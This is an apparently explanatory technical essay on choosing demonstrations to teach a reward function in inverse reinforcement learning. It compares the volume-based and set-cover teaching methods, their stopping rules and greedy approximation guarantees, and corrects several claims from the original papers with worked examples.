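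The two methods can score the same demonstration differently, as they do in the corridor with a star at one end and a diamond at the other. Adding the two constraints that define the policy there, d − s ≥ 0 and 2c − (d − s) ≥ 0, gives 2c ≥ 0, so the constraint c ≥ 0 (a grey cell is never a reward) is redundant. Most paths in the corridor teach only this redundant constraint. Such a path halves the hypercube, so it gets a fairly high score from the volume method, but its set-cover score is zero. The path is unnecessary if the teacher also gives the two useful paths, which together imply c ≥ 0. If the teacher could give only that one path, though, giving it would still be better than giving nothing.

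The count also leaves out path length. Brown and Niekum remark that the approach extends easily to demonstrations with unequal costs, for example when some are dangerous to perform. In set cover, the standard way to do this is to divide each candidate's count by its cost. On the six-cell grid, with a cost of one per step, this does slightly worse than ignoring cost. The one-step path from the bottom left covers one constraint per step, while the four-step path from the top right covers two constraints, or half a constraint per step. The greedy teacher therefore picks the short path first and then still needs the long one, for five steps in total instead of four. This doesn't happen if the teacher may show single steps, because the step "top right, down" covers both constraints.

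### The case for the method

The main argument for covering constraints is that the algorithm can identify missing ones even when the region is very small. A volume estimate falls to zero once none of the sampled weight vectors lies inside the region, and no further demonstration can then improve it. A missing constraint stays on the list however little of the region it would remove. If the teacher demonstrates two equally good actions in the same state, the resulting pair of opposite constraints confines the weights to a plane, which has no volume, although many wrong rewards may lie in it. A covering algorithm treats these as two entries on the list and continues with the remaining constraints.

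There is also no threshold to tune for each task. With the set-cover method the teacher knows from the start what has to be covered, and the loop ends when nothing is missing, provided the candidates contain every constraint on the list. (In practice a programmer still has to decide when two computed vectors count as equal, because rounding makes exact matches rare. That number depends on the arithmetic and not on the task.)

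Brown and Niekum also stress that their set-cover method requires little computation from the teacher. It computes one optimal policy, evaluates that policy once, solves a batch of small linear programs and does some counting. This takes far less computation than trying every set of demonstrations on the learner. It is a weaker argument against the volume method, which also computes the optimal policy once and never runs the learner, so the set-cover method avoids only the sampling.

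The number of demonstrations in the cover also measures how hard a task is to teach. Brown and Niekum propose it as the first rigorous measure of this difficulty for inverse reinforcement learning that is also efficient to compute. The individual constraints are often easy to interpret, so a teacher can use the list to see what a demonstration is for. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* calls such a constraint a "knowledge component", a piece of the reward function such as the relation between two features.

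### From "equivalence" to "reduction"

In the abstract of their 2018 preprint, Brown and Niekum claimed "an equivalence to the set cover problem". In the version published in 2019, they claimed "a reduction to the set cover problem", although the body of the paper still uses the older phrase "set cover equivalence". They also changed the definition of the teaching problem. In 2018 the loss was zero if the learner's reward lay in the equivalence class and infinite otherwise. In 2019 they used the policy loss with a tolerance ε, and claimed the link to set cover for ε = 0.

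A full cover is sufficient but not necessary, even at ε = 0. With a tolerance above zero, a learner can succeed on fewer demonstrations than a full cover contains. At ε = 0, if the teacher's weights are (−1, −4), a learner who sees only the path from the bottom right might still infer exactly those weights. It would then lose no reward, although the constraint w1 ≤ 2.539·w0 is still missing. A full cover becomes roughly necessary when the teacher has to allow for every reward consistent with the demonstrations. There are exceptions even then, since a wrong decision in a state the learner never reaches doesn't reduce its return.

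Ties between actions can also make the algorithm choose more trajectories than it needs. Suppose a policy's constraints are w0 ≥ w1, w1 ≥ w0, w0 ≤ 0 and w1 ≤ 0. The weights must be equal, so w0 ≤ 0 and w1 ≤ 0 each make the other redundant, and the single pass deletes whichever it tests first. If it deletes w0 ≤ 0, a trajectory that contains w0 ≥ w1, w1 ≥ w0 and w0 ≤ 0 determines the region completely, but the algorithm still adds another trajectory to cover w1 ≤ 0, which remains on the list. If no actions tie, each piece of the boundary has only one possible unit vector, so matching the class and covering the list are the same problem.

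Brown and Niekum propose using the size of the greedy cover as a lower bound on the number of queries needed by an active learner, which picks its own questions. The bound applies to a learner that must be certain of behaving as the teacher does. A learner that accepts a good guess can use fewer queries. Even a learner that needs certainty might use fewer if it chooses its questions well, because the greedy cover is not always the smallest.

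## When the teacher should stop

On the six-cell grid, both methods stop after the path from the top right. The volume method stops because few enough rewards remain, and the set-cover method stops because the remaining reward region matches the policy's equivalence class.

### The floor under the volume

The remaining region always contains the whole equivalence class, so its volume can't fall below that of the class. The sampled estimate likewise can't fall below the share of samples inside the class, because those samples satisfy every constraint the teacher can show. On the six-cell grid, the class fills 4.9% of the hypercube. If the user sets the threshold at 1%, the 2012 algorithm loops forever, because it adds a demonstration only when that demonstration shrinks the region.

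The floor also differs between tasks. The demonstrations that Cakmak and Lopes selected leave a share of 0.16 in Task 1 and 0.0006 in Task 2, and their results table labels these values "optimal". If they are the floors, a teacher with a threshold of 0.1 would never stop in Task 1, and in Task 2 could stop with a region more than 160 times as large as necessary. The floor can vary even when the reward is fixed, since Larian and colleagues found that ambiguity depended on the layout in a test of 200 random grids.

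The corridor with a star at one end and a diamond at the other shows the problem in exact numbers, which neither paper works out. The star stays at 1 and the grey cells at −1, and only the diamond's value changes. As before, two paths determine the policy.

| Value of the diamond | Share left after the first path | Share left after both | Thresholds that stop at the right moment |
|---|---|---|---|
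| 2 | 25% | 16.7% | above 16.7%, up to 25% |
| 4 | 8.3% | 4.2% | above 4.2%, up to 8.3% |
| 6 | 4.2% | 1.4% | above 1.4%, up to 4.2% |

The ranges in the last column don't overlap, so a threshold that works for one row either never ends the teaching in another or ends it one path too early. If the diamond is worth 6 and teaching stops after the first path, the learner may conclude that the agent is avoiding the star. It then walks to the diamond from everywhere, which loses 1 unit of reward when it starts two steps from the star and 3 when it starts next to it.

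Brown and Niekum also object that the threshold limits the volume of the region, whereas the teaching problem limits policy loss.

The loop condition printed in the 2012 paper has a smaller problem. Cakmak and Lopes' score has a minus sign, so it starts at −1 and rises towards 0, and the loop runs while the score is below ε. Most readers would assume ε is positive, but then the loop never ends. The condition does work with a negative ε. For example, ε = −0.05 ends the loop once 5% or less remains.

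### Stopping when nothing helps

For their experiments, Brown and Niekum removed the threshold, and their version of the volume method stops when no new candidate reduces the estimated share. In the corridor, this rule ends the teaching after two paths in all three rows of the table.

With exact volumes, this rule is as strict as requiring a full cover, although Brown and Niekum don't make this argument. If the region has positive volume and a candidate's constraint excludes one of its points, the constraint also excludes nearby interior points, so showing that candidate would remove some volume. When no candidate would remove any, the region therefore already satisfies every candidate's constraints. If the candidates include every optimal action in every state, the region is then exactly the equivalence class.

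In practice, the rule uses an estimate, so it also stops when the region a candidate demonstration would remove happens to contain no sampled vectors. This becomes more likely as the number of features grows.

A learner can also decide when to stop, but it must do so without knowing the class. *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) has a robot announce when it has seen enough. The announcement is correct if the robot's regret (another name for policy loss) is at most ε. A limit on loss transfers between tasks better than a limit on volume, at least if the rewards are in the same units.

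The paper's baselines are two rules from supervised learning. Under one, the robot stops when its inferred policy hasn't changed over p consecutive demonstrations. Under the other, it sets some demonstrations aside and stops when its policy predicts all the actions in them. Both can stop too early when demonstrations are redundant. On the six-cell grid, suppose a half-space learner sees the paths from the bottom right, the bottom middle and the bottom left, in that order. The last two add no constraint, so its policy need not change. With p = 2, it then stops before seeing the path from the top right.

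### Two equally good actions

The volume method can stop before the teaching is complete. Once the teacher has shown two equally good actions in one state, the region can become flat, so its volume is zero. The estimate is then below any threshold and no candidate can reduce it further, so the method stops under either rule.

Brown and Niekum give an example on a grid with one terminal cell, where the agent can start in any other cell. The volume method estimated the uncertainty as zero and returned a set with no demonstration from the upper right cell. The learner could not tell whether red cells were better or worse than grey ones, or what to do in that cell.

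The greedy choice makes this outcome likely. Once a demonstration has passed through a state with a tie, the candidate that takes the other action there removes all the remaining volume, so the teacher always picks it next. A smaller example, which is not from their paper, shows how much this can leave out. Suppose the agent faces one of three choices, each of a single step:

- star or diamond, which are worth the same;
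- star or triangle, where the star is worth more;
- star or circle, where the star is worth more.

Every first demonstration leaves 50% of the hypercube, so the teacher may begin with any of them. If it first shows the star chosen over the diamond, it next shows the diamond chosen over the star. The volume drops to zero, and the learner has learned nothing about the triangle or the circle. If it begins with the star over the triangle, it goes on to the diamond over the star (16.7% left) and then the star over the diamond (0%), and never shows the circle. If it begins with the circle, it leaves out the triangle in the same way.

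Brown and Niekum state the problem too broadly, for any state with two optimal actions. Two equally long routes over the same kind of ground have the same feature expectations, so the difference vector is zero and the constraint rules out nothing. The region becomes flat only if the tied actions collect different features with the same total reward. This may be the case in Cakmak and Lopes' Task 1, where the demonstration starts at a point with two equally long routes and the two kinds of ground have the same reward weight. If one route crosses more dark ground, showing both would cut the share from 0.16 to zero.

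Brown and Niekum mention one solution, a deterministic teacher, which always takes the same action in a given state. In the example above, a teacher that always takes the star stops after three demonstrations, which leave 50%, 33.3% and 25%. The learner never finds out that the diamond is just as good, but it loses nothing by always taking the star. The teacher also has to break ties consistently across states, which Brown and Niekum don't discuss. If it takes the star over the diamond in one state and the diamond over the star in another, the region still becomes flat, even though the policy is deterministic. Adding a tiny bonus to the star before computing the policy would prevent this.

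The other reply is to use a better sampler. Hit-and-run sampling moves at random inside the region, so it doesn't waste samples on the rest of the hypercube. Brown and Niekum point out that it needs interior points, which a flat region doesn't have, and long runs before the samples are reliable. A teacher could instead measure the size of the region within the slice. Showing the star over the triangle still removes half of the rewards that value the star and the diamond equally. The teacher could then continue after a tie, but it would have to compare regions by dimension first and size second.

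The set-cover method doesn't stop early in this example. Its list has four constraints, two for the tie and one each for the triangle and the circle. It gives four demonstrations, one more than the deterministic teacher needs.

### When the list never empties

The set-cover loop can also fail in the opposite way, by never ending. Brown and Niekum prove that it always terminates, but their proof assumes the teacher can show every optimal action in every state. The algorithm as printed doesn't guarantee this, because it collects constraints from all states but generates candidate demonstrations only from the possible starting states. A needed constraint can be missing from the candidates in at least three ways, none of which Brown and Niekum discuss.

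Suppose the agent on the six-cell grid can start only in the bottom row. The list still contains the constraint w1 ≤ 2.539·w0, which comes only from the decision in the top right cell, and no candidate demonstration visits that cell. After the first demonstration, every candidate scores zero, but the loop keeps adding them. The missing constraint doesn't matter here, because an agent that starts in the bottom row and follows the teacher's policy never reaches the top right cell. The volume method with the no-improvement rule stops correctly, at 12.5%.

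A teacher that samples too few rollouts can miss constraints. If it chooses at random between two tied actions, all m trajectories sampled from a state may begin with the same action. This happens with probability 2^(1−m), or about 6% for m = 5. With ten such states, each the only source of its own constraints, the chance of missing at least one constraint is nearly a half.

The definition of the behavioral equivalence class includes a constraint for every optimal action, so when two actions are equally optimal, the list of constraints to cover contains two opposite ones. A deterministic teacher only demonstrates one of them. Assuming a deterministic teacher fixes the volume method, but it makes the set-cover loop run forever unless the teacher builds the list only from the actions its own policy takes.

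Building the list from the candidates themselves fixes all three failures. Brown and Niekum do this for continuous state spaces, where nobody can list every state. They sample optimal trajectories and use them both to build the constraints and as candidates. Larian and colleagues do it for finite grids, and their method reached complete coverage in every setting they tested. Their list keeps the redundant constraints, but a teacher could remove those afterwards and the loop would still end, because every remaining constraint would come from some candidate. The guarantee is weaker, though, because an empty list means only that the learner has seen everything the candidates can show, which may be less than the full class.

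Ties can also keep the loop running when they make two constraints equivalent, because the redundancy test keeps only one of them. Suppose the star and the diamond are worth the same, and the list keeps "diamond at least as good as triangle" but not "star at least as good as triangle". If no candidate demonstration shows the diamond over the triangle, the loop never ends, even though a learner who has seen the tie and the star over the triangle can already infer the missing constraint.

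The teacher can avoid this by running the redundancy test after each demonstration on every constraint still on the list, and deleting those implied by the constraints shown so far. This takes a few more small linear programs per round. Without ties the extra test makes no difference, because each constraint on the list is then the only one that can define its piece of the boundary.

### Rewards on the edge of the class

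Even a complete cover doesn't guarantee zero policy loss, because Brown and Niekum's proposition can fail on the boundary of the equivalence class. On the six-cell grid, the weights w0 = 0 and w1 = −1 satisfy both constraints but let the learner wander among the white cells forever.

Suppose the teacher's weights are again −1 and −4. A learner that infers (0, −1) and chooses with equal probability among the actions it considers optimal has an average loss of 4.33 over the five starting cells, nearly five times the 0.90 average for the learner that saw only the weaker demonstration and inferred equal weights. If the learner that infers (0, −1) never enters the terminal cell, its average loss is 7.19.

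The loss is much smaller on the other edge of the wedge. With weights of −1 and −2.539, the only tie is in the top right cell, between the long way round and the route through the grey cell. Choosing between them at random gives an average loss of 0.13.

Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), including Niekum, later identified this problem in *Value Alignment Verification*, which studies how a person can test whether a robot's values match their own. Using a similar grid of white and grey cells, they note that the reward with white cells at zero belongs to the class, yet allows policies that differ from the teacher's. Membership of the class is therefore necessary for alignment but not sufficient. They fix this by making the inequalities strict, so that each optimal action has to be better than every non-optimal one. If these strict inequalities hold, they argue, every policy that is optimal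 for the robot is also optimal for the person.

Using strict instead of non-strict constraints doesn't change when the teacher should stop. Both versions of a constraint have the same boundary plane, so the teacher needs the same demonstrations for either. With strict constraints, though, the learner has to pick a reward away from the boundary.

But strict inequalities are not enough when the teacher has several optimal actions. Brown and colleagues compare optimal actions with non-optimal ones and place no condition on how the tied optimal actions compare with each other. In an example that is not theirs, an agent can take a gem worth 1.5 or walk into a second room and choose between a star and a diamond, each worth 1. Discounting doesn't affect the example. The teacher takes the gem, but in the second room it would choose at random.

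Now suppose the robot's reward is 3 for the star, −1 for the diamond and 1.5 for the gem. By this reward, the second room is worth 1 on average under the teacher's policy, less than the gem's 1.5, so the strict inequality holds. But the robot would walk into the second room and take the star instead of choosing at random, and the star is worth only 1 to the teacher. To exclude this reward, the test must also include the two opposite constraints from the tie, which force the star and the diamond to be worth the same.

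## What the greedy guarantees promise

A teacher that stops at the right moment may still have shown more demonstrations than necessary, because greedy choice never takes back an early pick. Each paper has a theorem about how far greedy choice can fall short of the best choice, and both give the factor 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. Cakmak and Lopes apply it to the volume score, and Brown and Niekum apply it to the number of demonstrations. Neither theorem is correct as printed. Both papers take the factor from Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher (1978), *An analysis of approximations for maximizing submodular set functions—I*, where it applies to the amount that a fixed number of greedy picks achieves. With the factor applied that way, both methods have a sound guarantee, at least for a half-space learner.

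### Diminishing returns

Let f(D) measure how much a set of demonstrations D achieves. The function is monotone if adding a demonstration never lowers it. It is submodular if a demonstration adds at least as much to a small set as to any larger set that contains the small one. For A ⊆ B and a demonstration x outside B,

f(A ∪ {x}) − f(A) ≥ f(B ∪ {x}) − f(B)

The fraction of the hypercube that the teacher has removed has both properties. In the corridor with a star and a diamond, the path from four steps away removes 58.3% of the hypercube if the teacher shows it first, but only another 8.3% if the teacher has already shown the path from five steps away.

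The size of the set of weight vectors that the demonstrations rule out is monotone and submodular, because each demonstration rules out the same vectors whatever else the learner has seen, and ruling out a vector twice gains nothing. The same is true of any function that measures the size of a union of sets, such as the set-cover method's count of covered constraints.

The sampled estimate is also a coverage function, with each sampled vector weighted 1/N, as long as the teacher uses the same random vectors throughout. The theorem therefore holds exactly for the estimate, and sampling error matters only when the estimate is used in place of the true volume.

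### Where the 63% comes from

The proof is short. Let f start at zero, let f\* be the most that any k demonstrations can achieve, and let fᵢ be what the greedy teacher has achieved after i picks. If the teacher now added all k of the best demonstrations, it would reach at least f\*, so together they would add at least f\* − fᵢ. By submodularity their separate gains sum to at least that much, so at least one of them would gain (f\* − fᵢ)/k or more. The greedy teacher takes the largest gain on offer, so every pick closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap. After l picks the gap is at most (1 − 1/k)ˡ·f\*, which is smaller than e^(−l/k)·f\*. Hence

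f(l greedy picks) ≥ (1 − e^(−l/k)) · f(best k)

With l = k, this gives 1 − 1/e, or about 63.2%. For small k, the bound before rounding, 1 − (1 − 1/k)^k, is noticeably better, at 75% for two picks and 67.2% for five.

Nemhauser and Wolsey (1978), in *Best Algorithms for Approximating the Maximum of a Submodular Set Function*, showed that no algorithm with a comparable amount of computation can guarantee more than the greedy algorithm does. With more computation, the teacher can try every candidate as the first demonstration and continue greedily from each, which raises the guarantee for five picks from 67.2% to 74.7%. With 81 candidates, that means running the greedy loop 81 times.

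### The volume theorem, repaired

Cakmak and Lopes print their theorem as

G(D_greedy) ≥ (1 − 1/e) · G(D_optimal)

Their score G is minus the share of the hypercube that remains. Removing the minus signs reverses the inequality, so the greedy set would have to leave at most 63% of the share that the best set leaves. This is impossible unless the best set leaves nothing. On the six-cell grid, the path from the top right leaves 4.9%, the least any set of demonstrations can leave, but the inequality requires 3.1% or less.

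Most of the proof sketch for the 2012 theorem is correct, including the argument that G is monotone and submodular. However, G starts at −1, and the 1978 theorem requires a nonnegative function. Adding 1 fixes this, because 1 + G(D) is the fraction of the hypercube removed. The greedy and optimal sets must also be the same size, a condition that the 2012 theorem omits and Cakmak's thesis includes. With these corrections, k greedy demonstrations remove at least 63% of the volume that the best k would remove.

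That is a much weaker result than it sounds, because the teacher cares about what is left. If the best k demonstrations leave 0.1% of the hypercube, they remove 99.9%. Greedy choice must then remove at least 63.1%, so it may leave 36.9%, a region 369 times as large. More picks improve the bound. For k = 5:

| Greedy picks | Share removed, at least | Share left, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 63.1% | 36.9% |
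| 10 | 86.4% | 13.6% |
| 20 | 98.1% | 1.9% |
| 35 | 99.8% | 0.19% |

It takes 35 picks, seven times as many as the best set has, before the bound comes within 0.1 percentage points of the best five. (Without the rounding to an exponential, 31 are enough.)

Demonstrations that weren't chosen greedily can also meet the 63% factor. No set can remove more than 100% of the hypercube, so any set that leaves less than 36.8% meets it. Four of the five single paths on the six-cell grid do. In Cakmak and Lopes' user study, 80 amateurs recruited online chose demonstrations for the four navigation tasks, and many of them met the factor too. Those who had read a paragraph of advice left 31%, 30%, 11% and 24% on average, which meets the factor in every task. Those without advice left 34%, 54%, 23% and 39%, which is certain to meet it in two. The algorithm never left more than 16%, far better than its theorem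 requires.

Greedy choice can still come close to the worst case, even with only two features. The following example is in neither paper. Measure volume on a disc, so that a region's share is its angle divided by 360°, and let the true weights point in the direction 0°. The teacher has three candidate demonstrations:

| Candidate | Directions still possible | Share left |
|---|---|---|
| A | −1° to 179° | 50% |
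| B | −179° to 1° | 50% |
| C | −80° to 80° | 44.4% |

A and B together leave 2°, or 0.6%. The greedy teacher starts with C because C leaves the least of any single demonstration, and then adds A or B, which leaves 81°, or 22.5%. These two picks remove 78% of what the best pair removes, just above the 75% bound. The third pick brings the remainder down to 0.6%, the same as A and B alone. Because A and B make both of C's constraints redundant, the set-cover method gives C a score of zero and needs only two demonstrations.

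Cakmak and Lopes acknowledge that the algorithm may miss the best demonstration when the teacher's policy is stochastic. They argue that small errors in each pick cause only a small loss, and the gap argument supports this. If every pick gains at least a fraction c of the largest gain available, the guaranteed factor becomes 1 − e^(−c). For example, if the teacher chooses a start state that always leaves 10% of the region when another trajectory would have left 2%, then c = 90/98 for that pick. If no pick does worse, the factor is still about 60%.

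### The number of demonstrations

For the set-cover method, the theorem guarantees that k greedy demonstrations cover at least 63% as many needed constraints as any k demonstrations could. Brown and Niekum instead make a claim about the number of demonstrations. Their Proposition 3 calls the algorithm "a (1 − 1/e)-approximation to the minimum number of demonstrations" that define the equivalence class, and their Theorem 2 extends this to the teaching problem. Read literally, this is impossible, because no algorithm can use fewer than the minimum. Greedy choice can also use more than 1/0.632, or 1.58, times the minimum, so inverting the fraction doesn't correct the claim.

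The three interpreters, of whom the greedy employer hires all three when two would do, translate directly into a teaching problem. An agent starts in one of three rooms and takes one object, which ends the episode. Every room contains a star, and the teacher always takes it. There are also six kinds of less valuable object, numbered 1 to 6, and each kind has its own feature weight:

- Room A contains objects 1, 2 and 3.
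- Room B contains objects 4, 5 and 6.
- Room C contains objects 2, 3, 4 and 5.

The teacher must cover six constraints, each requiring the star to be worth at least as much as one of the objects. Rooms A and B together cover all six. The greedy teacher takes Room C first because it covers four, and then still needs both A and B.

| Demonstrations | Constraints covered | Share of hypercube left |
|---|---|---|
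| C | 4 | 20% |
| C and A | 5 | 16.7% |
| C, A and B | 6 | 14.3% |
| A and B | 6 | 14.3% |

The last column follows because the star's weight has probability 1/(m + 1) of being the largest of m + 1 weights drawn independently from the same range. The volume method therefore makes the same three picks as the set-cover method. After two picks, greedy choice has covered five of a possible six constraints, or 83%, which is well above the theorem's lower bound.

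Showing three rooms instead of two gives a ratio of 1.5, still below 1.58, but a larger example exceeds that limit. Suppose two rooms contain fifteen different objects each. Four more rooms divide the same thirty objects among them, with 16, 8, 4 and 2 objects, and each draws half of its objects from each of the first two rooms. The greedy teacher starts with the room of 16 because 16 is more than 15. That leaves seven objects uncovered in each of the first two rooms, so it shows the room of 8 next, and it continues this way until it has shown four rooms where two were enough. Roughly doubling the number of objects adds one more room to the greedy set and none to the best one, so no constant factor can bound the ratio between their sizes.

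What does hold is a logarithm. Chvátal (1979), in *A Greedy Heuristic for the Set-Covering Problem*, proved that the ratio between the greedy cost and the best cost grows at most logarithmically with the size of the largest set. For sets of equal cost he credits the result to Johnson and Lovász. Written out, greedy choice uses at most H(d) times the minimum, where d is the largest number of needed constraints in any one demonstration and

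H(d) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/d ≈ ln d + 0.58

To see why, suppose each greedy pick has a weight of 1, split evenly among the constraints it newly covers, so that a pick with four new constraints gives each a quarter. The weights add up to the number of picks. Now suppose a demonstration in the smallest full set contains d needed constraints. Just before the teacher covers the first of these, all d are missing, so this demonstration would score d. The greedy pick scores at least as much, so the first constraint gets a weight of at most 1/d. By the same reasoning, the next gets at most 1/(d − 1), and the last at most 1. The weights of the constraints in this demonstration therefore add up to at most H(d), and the same bound holds for every demonstration in the smallest set.

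The bound depends on how long the demonstrations are. If the teacher shows single steps and each state has four actions, d is at most 3 and H(3) = 1.83. A trajectory of 20 steps could in principle contain 60 needed constraints, and H(60) = 4.68. The teacher usually needs fewer demonstrations when they are longer, but the guarantee that the set is close to the smallest possible is weaker.

Dividing the greedy set's size by H(d) gives a valid lower bound on the size of any full cover. When each demonstration is a single step and there are four actions, a greedy set of eleven means that every full cover has at least six demonstrations. This corrects Brown and Niekum's proposal to use the undivided size as a lower bound on the number of queries an active learner needs.

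Chvátal's theorem also holds when demonstrations have unequal costs and the greedy rule takes them into account, as algnotes' lecture notes *Greedy Set Cover III* explain. On the six-cell grid, this rule takes five steps instead of four, a ratio of 1.25, which is within the bound of 1.5 for d = 2.

For Proposition 3, Brown and Niekum cite both the paper by Nemhauser and colleagues and Wolsey's 1982 paper on covering problems with submodular functions. This may explain why the proposition applies the factor from one theorem to the quantity from the other. Wolsey's result generalises the logarithmic bound, and algnotes' *Set Cover / Wolsey's generalization* applies it to functions with whole-number values. The sampled volume method fits that case because it counts excluded vectors. If the teacher draws a thousand vectors and continues until no candidate excludes any more of them, it uses at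 most H(1000), or about 7.5, times as many demonstrations as the smallest set that excludes the same vectors.

### How much better an algorithm could do

*Optimally Teaching a Linear Behavior Cloning Agent* has the right kind of guarantee for its learner, which copies actions without inferring a reward. But its stated factor of log(|𝒜| − 1), where |𝒜| is the number of actions, can't be quite right either. With two actions the factor is zero, which would mean the teacher needs no demonstrations. The harmonic number H(|𝒜| − 1) works, and it equals 1 with two actions, so greedy choice is optimal in that case.

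The paper also proves that finding the smallest teaching set is NP-hard, by turning any set cover problem into a teaching problem for its learner. Any set cover problem can also be turned into an inverse reinforcement learning problem using the rooms with objects, since a room can contain any combination of objects. Finding the smallest full cover is therefore NP-hard for inverse reinforcement learning too.

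A better factor is unlikely in general. Feige proved in 1998 that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a factor that is any fixed percentage below the natural logarithm of the number of elements. Dinur and Steurer weakened that assumption to P ≠ NP in 2014. *Worst case analysis of a class of set covering heuristics* (Ho, 1982) shows that no rule in the family of greedy scoring rules it studies has a better worst case than the ordinary one.

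Greedy selection may do much better in typical cases than its worst-case guarantee, but there is little evidence for this. *Optimally Teaching a Linear Behavior Cloning Agent* reports that it found the smallest set of states in all twelve sizes of an artificial problem called the polygon tower. That problem is easy for greedy selection, though, because every state the teacher needs to show covers some constraint that no other state covers, and every other state covers only part of what a needed state covers. Greedy selection therefore never picks an unnecessary state.

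Larian and colleagues, including Brown, returned to the greedy step in 2026. They again justify it by submodularity, citing Nemhauser and colleagues, but don't state an approximation factor where they present the algorithm. Their method greedily chooses environments, then feedback within them. The logarithmic bound applies to each stage separately, so it doesn't limit how far the total amount of feedback can exceed the smallest amount possible across all environments. For example, one environment might expose ten constraints through ten separate demonstrations, while two others each expose a different five of them through a single demonstration. Because its objective minimises the number of environments first, the method chooses the one environment and shows ten demonstrations, although two would be enough.

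### Policy loss has no such factor

Neither theorem bounds the policy loss of a partly taught learner. A teacher could greedily choose demonstrations by how much each reduces the worst loss that the remaining rewards allow, but that score isn't submodular.

Suppose the star is worth 1 and the triangle and circle are worth 0. The first room offers the star or the triangle, the second offers the star or the circle, and the third offers all three. The agent is equally likely to start in any of them. Leaving ties aside, the worst average loss before teaching is 1. Showing the star over the circle in the second room reduces the loss by 1/3, because the learner may still prefer the triangle in the other two rooms. If the teacher has already shown the star over the triangle in the first room, the same demonstration reduces the loss by 2/3, from 2/3 to 0. The demonstration gains more when added to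 a larger set, so the gap argument no longer applies.

A full cover avoids the problem, but the logarithmic bound compares the greedy set only with the smallest full cover. It doesn't show how much smaller a set could be if the teacher accepts some loss.

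## How many demonstrations each method needs

Brown and Niekum measured how many demonstrations the two methods choose on random nine-by-nine grids and how well a learner does with them. The theorems do not establish either for an ordinary task. Each cell had one of eight features, and the discount factor was 0.95. A demonstration was a single state-action pair, meaning one cell and the action the teacher takes there. The volume method ran without a threshold and stopped when no candidate reduced its estimate.

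### The nine-by-nine grids

The learner used Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which assigns probabilities to rewards instead of only ruling some out. It assumes that the teacher takes action a in state s with probability proportional to e^(α·Q(s, a)), so better actions are more likely, and a larger α means a more reliable teacher. Brown and Niekum set α to 100, which makes an action whose return is 0.05 below the best about 150 times less likely than the best. This learner therefore comes close to a half-space learner. It separates actions less sharply when their returns are close, because an action only 0.005 worse is still 61% as likely as the best.

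Before the first demonstration, the learner assigned equal probability to all rewards. It then ran Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk that spends more time at more probable rewards, for 10,000 steps with a step size of 0.005, and kept the most likely reward. Brown and Niekum computed the best policy for that reward and measured its policy loss and the share of cells in which it takes an action that is suboptimal under the teacher's reward.

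| How the teacher chose | Pairs shown | Policy loss | Wrong actions | Teacher's run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume method, 10⁴ samples | 3.85 | 1.722 | 44.1% | 248 s |
| Volume method, 10⁵ samples | 5.15 | 1.539 | 31.4% | 568 s |
| Volume method, 10⁶ samples | 6.65 | 1.076 | 19.6% | 1,621 s |
| Volume method, 10⁷ samples | 8.45 | 0.555 | 18.6% | 10,291 s |
| Set cover | 17.16 | 0.001 | 0.7% | 0.97 s |
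| Set cover, redundant constraints kept | 66.74 | 0.001 | 0.6% | 12.4 s |
| Random choice | 17.70 | 0.015 | 10.1% | about 0 s |

The volume method chose the smallest sets, but the learner still took the wrong action in at least 18% of cells. A set that misses the loss tolerance doesn't solve the teaching problem, so its size doesn't measure efficiency.

On at least some grids, the volume method's sets were too small to cover every needed constraint, whichever pairs they contained. For single steps with four actions, a greedy cover is at most 1.83 times the size of the smallest one. The greedy sets average 17.16 pairs, so the smallest full covers must average at least about 9.4. The largest sets from the volume method average 8.45.

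Increasing the number of samples from 10⁴ to 10⁷ cut the performance loss by two thirds, although Brown and Niekum write that drawing more samples "only slightly improved performance loss". It also raised the run time to almost three hours per grid. The extra samples added fewer than five pairs, because the region soon becomes too small for the samples to hit.

Keeping the redundant constraints made the teacher show 67 of the 81 cells on average, but did not meaningfully improve the learner. The difference between 0.667% and 0.617% wrong actions is two actions in about four thousand, which Brown and Niekum attribute to the randomness of the learner's search.

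According to the table's caption, every row averages 20 grids, but this can't be true of the set-cover rows. Twenty whole numbers can't average 17.16, because their sum would be 343.2. Fifty can, with a sum of 858, and 0.667% matches 27 wrong actions in the 4,050 cells of fifty grids. The volume method's averages fit twenty grids but not fifty, so the two methods were probably not tested on the same grids. The gaps between them are far too wide for this to change the ranking, but small differences in the table deserve little weight.

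### What random choice achieves

For the random row, Brown and Niekum drew 20 state-action pairs from the optimal policy. Twenty random draws from 81 cells cover 17.8 different cells on average, so the 17.70 in the table is probably the number of pairs left after removing repeats. This row appears only in the extended version. The conference version has three of the volume rows and one row for set cover.

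Brown and Niekum conclude that set cover significantly reduces the number of pairs needed to teach a policy, compared with random sampling. Their table compares the two teachers at nearly the same number of pairs, about 17 each, and the learner ends up with 0.7% wrong actions with set cover and 10.1% with random sampling. This doesn't directly support their conclusion, because they did not measure how many random pairs would bring the learner down to 0.7%. As a rough ceiling, if 17 particular cells were all necessary and no other cell could replace any of them, a random teacher that never repeats a cell would show 77 of the 81 cells on average before it had shown all 17. The real number is probably lower, because several cells can often supply the same constraint.

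The benefit of choosing demonstrations carefully depends on the measure. Random choice gives a policy loss of 0.015, about fifteen times that of set cover but far below the 0.555 of the best volume row. Picking pairs at random would be enough, on average, for a teacher who tolerates a loss of 0.02, but not for one who wants the right action in every cell, because random choice gets one cell in ten wrong.

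Set cover has both a low percentage of wrong actions and a low loss in return, but the two measures can differ because the percentage counts every wrong action equally. If two routes differ in return by 0.01, a learner that takes the worse one loses only 0.01, while one that walks into the most heavily penalised ground may lose far more. In the random row, the loss is about 0.0015 per percentage point of wrong actions. In the row for the volume method with 10⁷ samples, it is about 0.03, twenty times as much.

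This is probably because 17 pairs scattered over the grid give some information about most of the eight features, so the learner has only fine distinctions left to work out. With four to eight pairs, it can still be badly wrong about a feature, which leads to mistakes wherever that feature occurs.

Neither measure is better in general. Policy loss matches the teaching problem as Brown and Niekum define it, but its scale is arbitrary, since doubling the teacher's reward weights doubles every loss. The share of wrong actions has a fixed scale, but it gives a mistake that lowers the return by 0.01 the same weight as a disastrous one.

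### One path in 2012, seventeen pairs in 2019

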